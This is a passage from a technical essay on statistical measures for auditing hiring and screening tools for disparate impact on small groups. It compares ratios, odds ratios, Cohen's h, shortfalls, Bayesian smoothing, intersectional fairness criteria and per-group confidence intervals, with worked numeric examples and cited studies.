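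The step from one success to none causes the worst errors. It changes group B's transformed rate by 0.32, or two standard errors. If the tool had advanced nobody from group B, h would have been 0.64, which is 4.0 standard errors from parity. A fair tool that advances 10% of everyone would reject all 40 applicants from group B in 1.5% of audits, but the normal approximation puts the chance of a result that extreme below 1 in 10,000.

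The units are also hard to interpret. A difference of 5 percentage points means five people in every hundred, but 0.19 radians has no such plain meaning for an applicant. Cohen suggested labels of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, and advised researchers to avoid them if they had something better. By these labels, the tool's disparity falls just short of small. If a tool advanced 1% of group A and nobody from group B, h would be 0.20, so the total exclusion of group B would count as a small effect.

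Odds ratios have their own size labels, which conflict with those for h. *Overview Effect Sizes* (2025), a guide from the Center for Evidence Based Management (CEBMa), classes an odds ratio of 1.5 as small, 2.5 as medium and 4.0 as large. Boston's odds ratio of 4.8 is large on that scale, while its h of 0.12 is below the cutoff for small. The guide calls such labels arbitrary in many ways, since an effect that is small for job satisfaction may be large for fatal medical errors.

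### The shortfall

The shortfall is the number of additional people from a group whom the process would have selected at parity. DCI Consulting's *Minuscule Shortfalls* explains the usual calculation, which applies the overall selection rate to the group and subtracts the actual selections:

- shortfall = n_B × (x_A + x_B)/(n_A + n_B) − x_B

The tool advanced 102 of 1,040 applicants, so group B's expected count is 3.92 and its shortfall is 1.92. This calculation assumes a fixed number of interviews, so each extra interview for group B comes from group A. If the employer could add interviews, the auditor would instead apply group A's rate of 10% and get a shortfall of 2.

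The choice of method can matter. OFCCP noted in its 2020 rule that one threshold for practical significance was a shortfall of at least two people. The tool's shortfall is just below that threshold under the first method and just meets it under the second.

A shortfall is easy to explain to a court or a newspaper reader, and it shows how few people a striking ratio may concern. But it grows with the number of applicants. Combining four identical batches would multiply the tool's shortfall by four and leave the other measures unchanged. In the earlier case of 27,000 applicants per group and rates of 10% and 9.5%, the shortfall is about 68 despite a ratio of 0.95. The shortfall also adds no evidence about whether a disparity arose by chance. For the tool, its standard deviation is 1.85, so it is 1.04 standard deviations from zero, the same as in the two-proportion z test.

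An example from DCI Consulting shows how easily small numbers mislead. An employer selects one woman out of ten when the overall selection rate is 20%, a shortfall of one woman. DCI calls the gap statistically significant, but its figures imply that the employer selected four of 15 men, which puts the two rates only about one standard error apart.

### Forty-eight workers in Wichita

Dividing the shortfall by some total removes the effect of size, but the result depends heavily on which total is used. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (Tenth Circuit, 2012), Boeing had sold its Wichita division and dismissed all 10,671 workers. The new company, Spirit, hired 8,354 of them the next day. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that an age-neutral process would have hired 7,285 people over 40. Spirit hired 7,237, which was 48 fewer than expected and a difference of more than four and a half standard deviations.

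The trial judge found that the disparity had no practical significance, because Spirit had hired over 99% as many older workers as the expert's model predicted. According to LexBlog's *Tenth Circuit Raises Bar for Statistical Proof of Pattern or Practice Discrimination* (2012), the appeals court agreed that the gap was small and was statistically noteworthy only because there were thousands of decisions.

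The 99% figure is less reassuring than it seems because older workers made up 87.4% of those considered, so comparing them with the overall hiring rate mostly compared them with themselves. If Spirit considered all 10,671 workers, the court's figures imply that it hired about 78% of the older ones and 83% of the younger ones. Even if it had hired every younger worker, the older workers would still have received about 96% of their expected jobs.

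On the same assumption, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule. But older workers were about 1.3 times as likely to end up without a job at Spirit, although some had turned down offers. The odds ratio for being hired is about 0.7. The court may well have been right that 48 jobs out of 8,354 did not prove a deliberate policy, the claim before it. But that percentage was almost bound to be small, so it is a poor measure of the disparity.

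DCI Consulting reads the case as comparing the shortfall with all selections, which is an even weaker measure for a small group. The screening tool's shortfall is 1.9% of its 102 selections, and it would have been only 3.8% if the tool had rejected everyone in group B. The trial judge's version works better here because it compares the number selected from group B with the number expected, which gives 51%.

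### What comparisons of the measures have found

The table shows all five measures for the screening tool at the three cutoffs considered earlier. Only the score needed to advance differs between them. The second column gives the distance from parity at the original cutoff.

| Measure | Standard errors from parity | 10% of group A advance | 50% advance | 90% advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
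| Difference | 1.4 | 5.0 points | 14.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Odds ratio | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Cohen's h | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Shortfall | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

The odds ratio changes least as the cutoff moves. It would not change at all if the scores followed logistic curves, which resemble bell curves with slightly thicker tails. In Scanlan's example of four employers, the odds ratio ranged only from 0.40 to 0.45, while the ratio of hiring rates ranged from 0.45 to 0.79. An auditor who has only the two rates and wants to compare a selective process with a generous one would do better with the odds ratio than with their ratio or difference.

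None of the measures makes the evidence from group B's 40 applicants any stronger, since every distance from parity is below 1.96 standard errors.

In *Power and errors in adverse impact indices*, Switzer, Roth and Rosopa (2016) tested eight indices, including significance tests, courts' rules of thumb and effect sizes, at different levels of disparity, pool size and selectivity. No index did well in every condition. Fisher's exact test and the z test with a correction for small counts performed adequately most often, though some rules of thumb beat them in certain conditions. Because the study measured how well the indices detect disparities, it does not show which one best describes a disparity's size.

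Psychologists have tended to favor effect sizes. *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact* (Murphy and Jacobs, 2012) recommended the standardized difference between groups and the percentage of variance explained, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that group membership accounts for. Percentage of variance explained works poorly for small groups. Group membership explains about 0.1% of the variance in the screening tool's decisions. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates of 10% and 5%, it would explain 0.9%. The size of the disadvantaged group changes the result ninefold, although each applicant's chances are the same.

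A disparity can also be judged by its consequences. The statistician Joseph Gastwirth (2020), responding to OFCCP's proposed rule, argued for considering lost earnings and the number of employees affected. This adds a dollar amount to the shortfall count and addresses the First Circuit's point that a gap's importance depends on how it affects people. Gastwirth, Miao and Pan (2022) returned to the subject in *On the interplay between practical and statistical significance in equal employment cases*, which *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* describes as an improved set of guidelines.

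OFCCP considered most of these measures and kept the ratio. In its 2020 rule, it described the ratio as simple and clear, and cited a reference guide for judges that describes the odds ratio as harder to interpret than the ratio or the difference. For low selection rates, the rule generally required a gap of at least 3 percentage points. It allowed exceptions where rates were very low, such as 4% and 1%, if the odds ratio and other evidence supported a finding. At those rates the odds ratio is 0.24 and the ratio is 0.25, so the odds ratio adds almost no information. The fair-housing review attributes the rule's 2- and 5-point bands to selection rates, but in the rule itself they apply to gaps in pay.

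The rule justified the minimum with an example from a chapter by Oswald, Dunleavy and Shaw, in which an employer hires 5% of one group and 3.5% of another. The ratio is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the gap is only 1.5 percentage points. The odds ratio of 0.69 would also signal a problem, but the Cohen's h of 0.07 would not.

That chapter appeared in *Adverse Impact Analysis*, a 2017 collection edited by Morris and Dunleavy. Its introduction says that experts disagree meaningfully about which statistics to use. This disagreement has not changed practice much. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) finds that the four-fifths rule and the z test are still widely used despite their disadvantages. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used both to study pymetrics, a vendor whose assessments many employers use. It counted a position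 as showing adverse impact only if the disparity was both practically and statistically significant, tested each position separately, and corrected for the number of tests.

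## Corrected estimates for small groups

A group of 40 people with no positives has a measured rate of 0%, but few auditors would conclude that its true rate is zero. They can correct the measured rate by combining it with an assumption or with data about other people. Corrected rates vary less from batch to batch and are never zero, so an auditor can always divide by them. In a small group, however, the result depends heavily on the assumption or the added data, especially when the auditor reports a ratio.

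### Adding imaginary applicants

The simplest correction adds a small constant a to the count of positives and the same constant to the count of negatives:

- corrected rate = (x + a) / (n + 2a)

This amounts to adding 2a imaginary people, half of them successful. Bayesian statistics offers a justification, in which the auditor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing which rates seem plausible before any data arrive, and updates it with the counts. Setting a to 1 gives the average rate after updating a *uniform prior*, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Setting a to 0.5 does the same for the *Jeffreys prior*, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

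Suppose the screening tool had advanced none of the 40 applicants from group B. Group A's rate stays at about 10% under either prior, because adding one or two imaginary applicants barely changes a rate based on 1,000.

| Correction | Group B's rate | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 10 points |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/41 = 1.2% | 0.12 | 8.8 points |
| Uniform prior | 1/42 = 2.4% | 0.24 | 7.6 points |

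Statisticians use either prior when they want to assume as little as possible, yet the choice between them doubles the ratio while changing the difference by only 1.2 points.

Even in a larger group, the choice of prior strongly affects the corrected rate if there are no positives. With 0 successes among 4,000 applicants, the uniform prior would still give about twice the rate that the Jeffreys prior gives, though the difference between the two groups' rates would be almost identical under either prior. The choice matters less when there are more positives. With 20 successes among 400 applicants, the corrected rate is 5.2% under the uniform prior and 5.1% under the Jeffreys prior.

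The choice of prior can also change whether an auditor finds a violation. Updating a prior gives a range of plausible rates, called a *credible interval*. For 0 of 40, the 95% interval runs up to 8.6% under the uniform prior and 6.0% under the Jeffreys prior. Against a reference rate of exactly 10%, the ratio could be as high as 0.86 and 0.60, respectively. An auditor who requires the whole interval for the ratio to lie below 0.8 would therefore find a violation only with the Jeffreys prior.

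For rarer outcomes, both priors can reverse the direction of the disparity. If the tool advanced 1% of group A and nobody from group B, the corrected ratio would be 1.2 under the Jeffreys prior and 2.2 under the uniform prior, as if the tool favored group B. This happens because the imaginary applicants succeed half the time, far too often for an outcome this rare.

### A Bayesian test with four cells

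*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* bases a significance test on the uniform prior. The test has five steps, shown here for the tool that advances nobody from group B.

1. Count the people in four cells: group B advanced (0), group B rejected (40), everyone else advanced (100) and everyone else rejected (900).
2. If all four cells contain at least 30 people, use a large-sample Wald test.
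3. Otherwise add 1 to each cell, which gives 1, 41, 101 and 901.
4. Use these numbers to draw many random sets of four shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates shares that add up to 1.
5. Calculate the difference between the two groups' rates in each set and keep the middle 95% of the results. If that range excludes zero, report a violation.

For the tool, the differences average 7.7 points and range from about 1 to 11 points, so the test reports a violation. The Wald interval would have been far too narrow, at 8.1 to 11.9 points, because its formula treats group B's rate of 0% as exact. The switch at 30 prevents this. Because it applies to each cell, not the whole group, group B would need about 300 applicants at a true rate of 10% before the large-sample test applied.

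The test's prior of 1 in each of the four cells is equivalent to a separate uniform prior on each group's rate. Under this prior, rates near 50% are as plausible as rates near 1%. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that even a uniform prior is a modeling choice, and let auditors replace it with one based on historical results.

Their experiments used four data sets, covering income, reoffending, credit and school grades. They trained a model on 20 random divisions of each data set and compared the test with fixed limits. Nobody knows the true disparities in such data, so the experiments can show that the test gives more consistent results but not that it makes fewer errors. The error rates can be calculated for a group of 40 with a reference rate of 10%. The test flags a disadvantage only if nobody in the group advances, as the exact test did earlier, so it has the same false alarm rate of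 1.5% and detects a tool that halves group B's chances only 13% of the time. A Bayesian method with a flat prior has no more information than an ordinary test.

### Ratios across many small groups

Audits of combined characteristics, such as race, sex and nationality together, produce many small groups at once. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) extends the four-fifths rule to this setting with a criterion called differential fairness. For every pair of groups i and j and every outcome y, it requires

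- e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε

The number ε is the largest log ratio between groups for any outcome, ignoring its sign. At parity ε is 0, and a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22. For the tool's original rates of 10% and 5%, the ratio is 2 for advancement and 1.06 for rejection, so ε is ln 2, or 0.69. Because ε always uses the more extreme ratio, the auditor doesn't have to choose which outcome to count.

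ε also depends entirely on the group with the fewest positives. If nobody from group B advances, ε is infinite. Adding 1 to each count lowers it to 1.44, adding 0.5 gives 2.11, and adding 0.01 gives 6.0.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, looked for a better correction than an arbitrary constant. In the Adult census data, combining gender, race and nationality left a median of 172 people per group and five in the smallest. Their main proposal is a two-stage *hierarchical* model. A logistic regression first predicts each group's odds of a positive outcome by adding up separate effects for gender, race and nationality. Each group's actual odds are then assumed to follow a bell curve centered on that prediction, with a width estimated from the data. With this method, called *partial pooling*, a large group's estimate depends mostly on its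 own data, while a small group's estimate stays near the prediction.

To measure the benefit, Foulds and colleagues estimated ε from 1% of the data and compared the results with estimates from the full data. The table shows the average error in ε.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Constant added to each count | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
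| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.210 | 0.884 |

Because ε is a logarithm, an error of 2.105 means the largest ratio is wrong by a factor of about 8, and an error of 0.341 means a factor of 1.4. The hierarchical model reduced the error by 84% on Adult and 27% on COMPAS. The neural network was less accurate than the measured rates, so a Bayesian method does not guarantee accuracy. The comparison favors models that agree with one another, because the "true" value was the median of all the models' estimates from the full data.

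*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) simulated data with a known ratio of 19 between the most and least favored of six groups. One group had only 5% of the records. A Bayesian estimate was more accurate than the measured rates, smoothed counts or the bootstrap at every sample size tested. In small samples, the bootstrap was slightly worse than the measured rates because some resamples contained too few members of the small group.

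Foulds and colleagues also used their models to test whether COMPAS scores widen existing disparities. They calculated ε for the scores and subtracted ε for actual reoffending. Using the hierarchical model, they estimated an increase of about 0.5, with a 50% probability that it was between 0.35 and 0.65. An increase of 0.5 means the largest ratio between groups is about 1.65 times as large in the scores as in actual reoffending.

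### Borrowing from everyone else

Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, propose a simpler form of pooling called cross-prior smoothing. It still adds imaginary people to the small group, but they resemble everyone outside the group instead of succeeding half the time. If p′ is the rate outside the group and λ the number of imaginary people, then

- corrected rate = (x + λ × p′) / (n + λ)

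The method applies this formula to each of the four cells (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) for a model's predictions. The auditor can then calculate any accuracy measure from the corrected cells. For the tool that advances nobody from group B, the results depend on λ as follows.

| λ | Group B's rate | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.11 | 8.9 points |
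| 10 | 2.0% | 0.20 | 8.0 points |
| 20 | 3.3% | 0.33 | 6.7 points |

Briscoe and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS and on recent census data about income. They drew samples of 5 to 150 people from each of ten groups, a million times per sample size, and compared the results with the rate for the whole group. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error for all 15 measures in every group. The gain was largest for the prevalence threshold and smallest for the false positive rate. Adding 1 to every cell was less dependable. It did worse than no correction for some measures but better than cross-prior smoothing with a λ of 10 for others.

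They recommend a λ between 5 and 20 and a reference group of at least 100 people. Values of 40 or more tended to do worse than 10. Their formulas for bias and variance suggest why. Smoothing reduces the mean squared error only if the true gap between the group and everyone else is smaller than

- √(1 + 2n/λ) × the standard error of the group's measured rate

For a group of 40, this limit is 3 standard errors when λ is 10 and 1.7 when λ is 40. If the tool really advances 5% of group B and 10% of group A, a λ of 10 reduces the typical error in group B's rate from 3.4 points to 2.9. If it really advances nobody from group B, the measured rate is already correct and smoothing can only add error.

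The same paper proposes the MATCH test, which leaves the measured rate unadjusted and measures how unusual it would be in the reference group. For a selection rate, the auditor assumes the reference group's rate and calculates the binomial probability of a result at least as low in a group of the same size. If the true rate is 10%, the tool's original result of two successes among 40 is at the 22nd percentile, and no successes would be at the 1.5th.

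For measures such as the true positive rate, chance also determines the denominator, the number of actual positives in the group, so the test considers every possible denominator and weights each by its probability. Briscoe and colleagues illustrate the test with a worked example but do not report its error rates. They also note that the test treats the reference rate as exact. This is harmless with 1,000 people in the reference group, but it would have been a serious problem with the 69 documents in the legal study.

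### When pooling hides a disparity

Cross-prior smoothing produces a weighted average of the group's own rate and everyone else's:

- corrected rate = n/(n + λ) × own rate + λ/(n + λ) × everyone else's rate

On average, the correction shrinks the difference for a group of n people to n/(n + λ) of its true size. With a λ of 20, an auditor would on average see two-thirds of the true difference in a group of 40 and one-third in a group of 10. The ratio's distance from 1 shrinks by the same proportion. If the tool rejects all four members of a group, their corrected ratio is 20/24, or 0.83, whatever share of the other applicants the tool advances, and this meets the four-fifths rule.

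The objection to pooling is that it hides disparities in the groups with too little data to prove them. Suppose a hundred employers audit a tool that always rejects members of one such group, and each employer has four applicants from that group. Every employer could publish a corrected ratio of 0.83, although their combined records would show that the tool rejected all 400 applicants from the group.

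Briscoe and colleagues defend their assumption with the COMPAS data, arguing that if an auditor had no data on Black defendants, the figures for all other defendants would be a better guess than a uniform prior. In their figures, however, COMPAS flagged about 14% of Black defendants and 11% of the others, so the auditor would have guessed 11% for both groups, a ratio of 1.

A hierarchical model is less rigid because it estimates the strength of pooling from the data. If groups clearly differ from their predictions, the model widens the bell curve and pools less. But this estimate requires many groups, and the model can still miss a disparity that appears only when characteristics combine. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a classifier selects only Black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly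 split, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people alike. A regression that adds a race effect to a gender effect would predict 50% for Black women, whose true rate is zero. With ten Black women in the data and a pooling weight equivalent to 20 people, their corrected rate would be 33%.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy and Dudík, 2024) addresses part of this problem. Its regression also uses information from larger groups to estimate results for smaller groups, and it was considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for the smallest groups. The paper adds goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether the assumed structure matches the data and help identify the factors behind the differences. Such a test would detect the failure in the example of Black women if the group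 were large enough, but like any test it has little power when a group is tiny.

Measured rates don't protect small groups either, since a test on 40 people usually misses a tool that halves their chances. This is a fair defense of pooling if the auditor wants the most accurate estimate of each group's rate. It is much weaker if the auditor is certifying that a tool is fair, because pooling then lets the tool pass for a small group based on other people's results. An auditor who publishes pooled estimates should at least publish the raw counts beside them, so that someone can later combine the records.

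### Weighting a gap by the group's size

Kearns and colleagues devised the size-weighted gap mentioned earlier because they wanted to audit a vast number of overlapping groups. They pointed out that no imperfect model could be fair to every possible group, since one such group is the set of people it misclassifies. Their criterion requires, for every group in a chosen collection,

- share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

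The weighting lets them prove that, with enough data, the sample values are close to the true values for all groups at once. They say that statistical estimation requires some allowance for small groups.

The product equals the group's shortfall divided by the total number of people. For the tool's original result, the shortfall of 1.92 divided by 1,040 applicants is 0.18%. The weighted gap is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a disparity contributes to the total harm, but a poor measure of how badly the tool treats each member of the group.

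Weighting the gap by the group's share is also a poor allowance for chance, because it shrinks the gap and its standard error by the same factor and adds no evidence. If γ is 0.01, the permitted gap for group B, whose share is 3.8%, is 26 points, while chance alone would justify only about 9 points for 40 people at a rate of 10%. If the total number of applicants stays the same, halving the group's size doubles the permitted gap but increases the standard error by only 41%.

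Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, make this criticism on moral grounds, arguing that a standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others and that small groups often include people with a history of discrimination. With a γ of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, even though it may be small only because the data underrepresent it. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the ratio criterion behind differential fairness avoids this problem by covering every group regardless of size. However, the auditor then has to deal with the noise in the smallest group's ratio.

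Size weighting also gives auditors a reason not to collect data. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group. If that group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, and the accuracy figures stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14. With any limit between those values, the model would go from passing to failing, though it treats the group no worse.

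Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in real data by training models on growing fractions of a small group's records while keeping all the records of everyone else. In the Adult data and a set of bank records, the weighted gap rose for every small group. The pattern was less regular in data on medical spending and on Titanic passengers, but the gap rose at least initially for nearly all the small groups. When they increased all the groups together, the weighted gap stayed level or fell.

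### Gathering and combining data

Of the remedies, only collecting more data adds information about the small group. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, argue that a lack of data usually calls for better data collection rather than a cleverer algorithm. They add that fairness research has paid much attention to the size of groups in training data and less to their size in test data, where a shortage often makes it impossible to tell whether the model is fair. Collecting more personal data reduces privacy, as Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge.

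An employer with few applicants can combine its records over several years, as the federal Guidelines envisaged, or with those of other employers that use the same tool. But adding up the counts can create a disparity, as it did in the Berkeley admissions figures. Suppose one employer advances 10% of its 1,000 applicants from group A and 10% of its 40 from group B. Another advances 50% of 100 applicants from group A and 50% of 200 from group B. Neither employer's rates differ between the groups, but the combined rates are 13.6% for group A and 43.3% for group B, a ratio of 3.2.

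The auditor can avoid this by comparing the groups within each employer and combining only the results. For each employer, the auditor calculates group B's shortfall and its variance, then adds up the shortfalls and variances separately. Statisticians call this the Mantel–Haenszel method. In the two-employer example, both shortfalls are zero, so the total is zero. If five employers each had the screening tool's original result, the total shortfall would be 9.6 people with a standard deviation of 4.1. That is 2.3 standard deviations from zero, compared with 1.04 for one employer. The combined result describes the tool's average effect, so it can hide an employer whose settings or applicants are unusual.

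### Publishing each group's rate with its interval

Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting each group's own figure with a confidence interval, instead of a ratio or a difference, and letting experts in the field judge how large a gap matters and how certain it needs to be. An auditor then does not have to choose a reference group, and noise in one group's data does not affect the other groups' figures.

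For the screening tool, an auditor could publish the following 95% intervals, which use the score method for a single rate.

| Group | Advanced | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| B, original result | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| B, nobody advanced | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |

The table shows that group B's original result is compatible with anything from near-exclusion to an advantage. It needs no prior and also works when a group has no positives.

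Petersen and colleagues tried this kind of reporting on two risk models. The first used 4,652 records from Catalonia to predict whether young offenders would reoffend. They left out groups with fewer than 100 people in the test data, but the intervals were still so wide that they could hardly tell whether the model was fair. The second predicted depression from a national health registry, with about 160,000 people in the test data and at least 2,000 in each group. Its intervals were narrow enough to show real differences between groups in how well the model separated people with and without the diagnosis.

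Many readers will compare the groups by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, which the fair-housing review showed to be too strict a test. If nobody from group B advances, the two intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is significant at the 5% level in a two-proportion z test. An auditor can prevent this misreading by adding an interval for the difference.

Regulators who need a pass-or-fail result can also get one from separate intervals for each group. Himmelreich and colleagues propose requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead of equal performance across groups. Under the "optimist's" version of their rule, a model passes unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum. Under the "pessimist's" version, it passes only if the data show that every group is above it. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 85% and a model is right for 36 of the 40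 people in a group. An interval of 1.64 standard errors on each side runs from 82% to 98%. Because this interval includes 85%, the model passes the optimist's version for this group and fails the pessimist's.

The pessimist's version, like the reversed test that Singh and colleagues suggest, counts a small group's wide interval against the model, so it encourages developers to collect data. The optimist's version could discourage them, since a developer might prefer not to find out how the model performs. In tests on 18 data sets, scores under both versions tended to rise as the researchers added data, apparently because the models also became more accurate. The approach suits accuracy better than hiring, because the number of vacancies limits how many people an employer can select from any group. An employer with 100 interviews to offer and 10,000 applicants could not interview 8% of every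 group.
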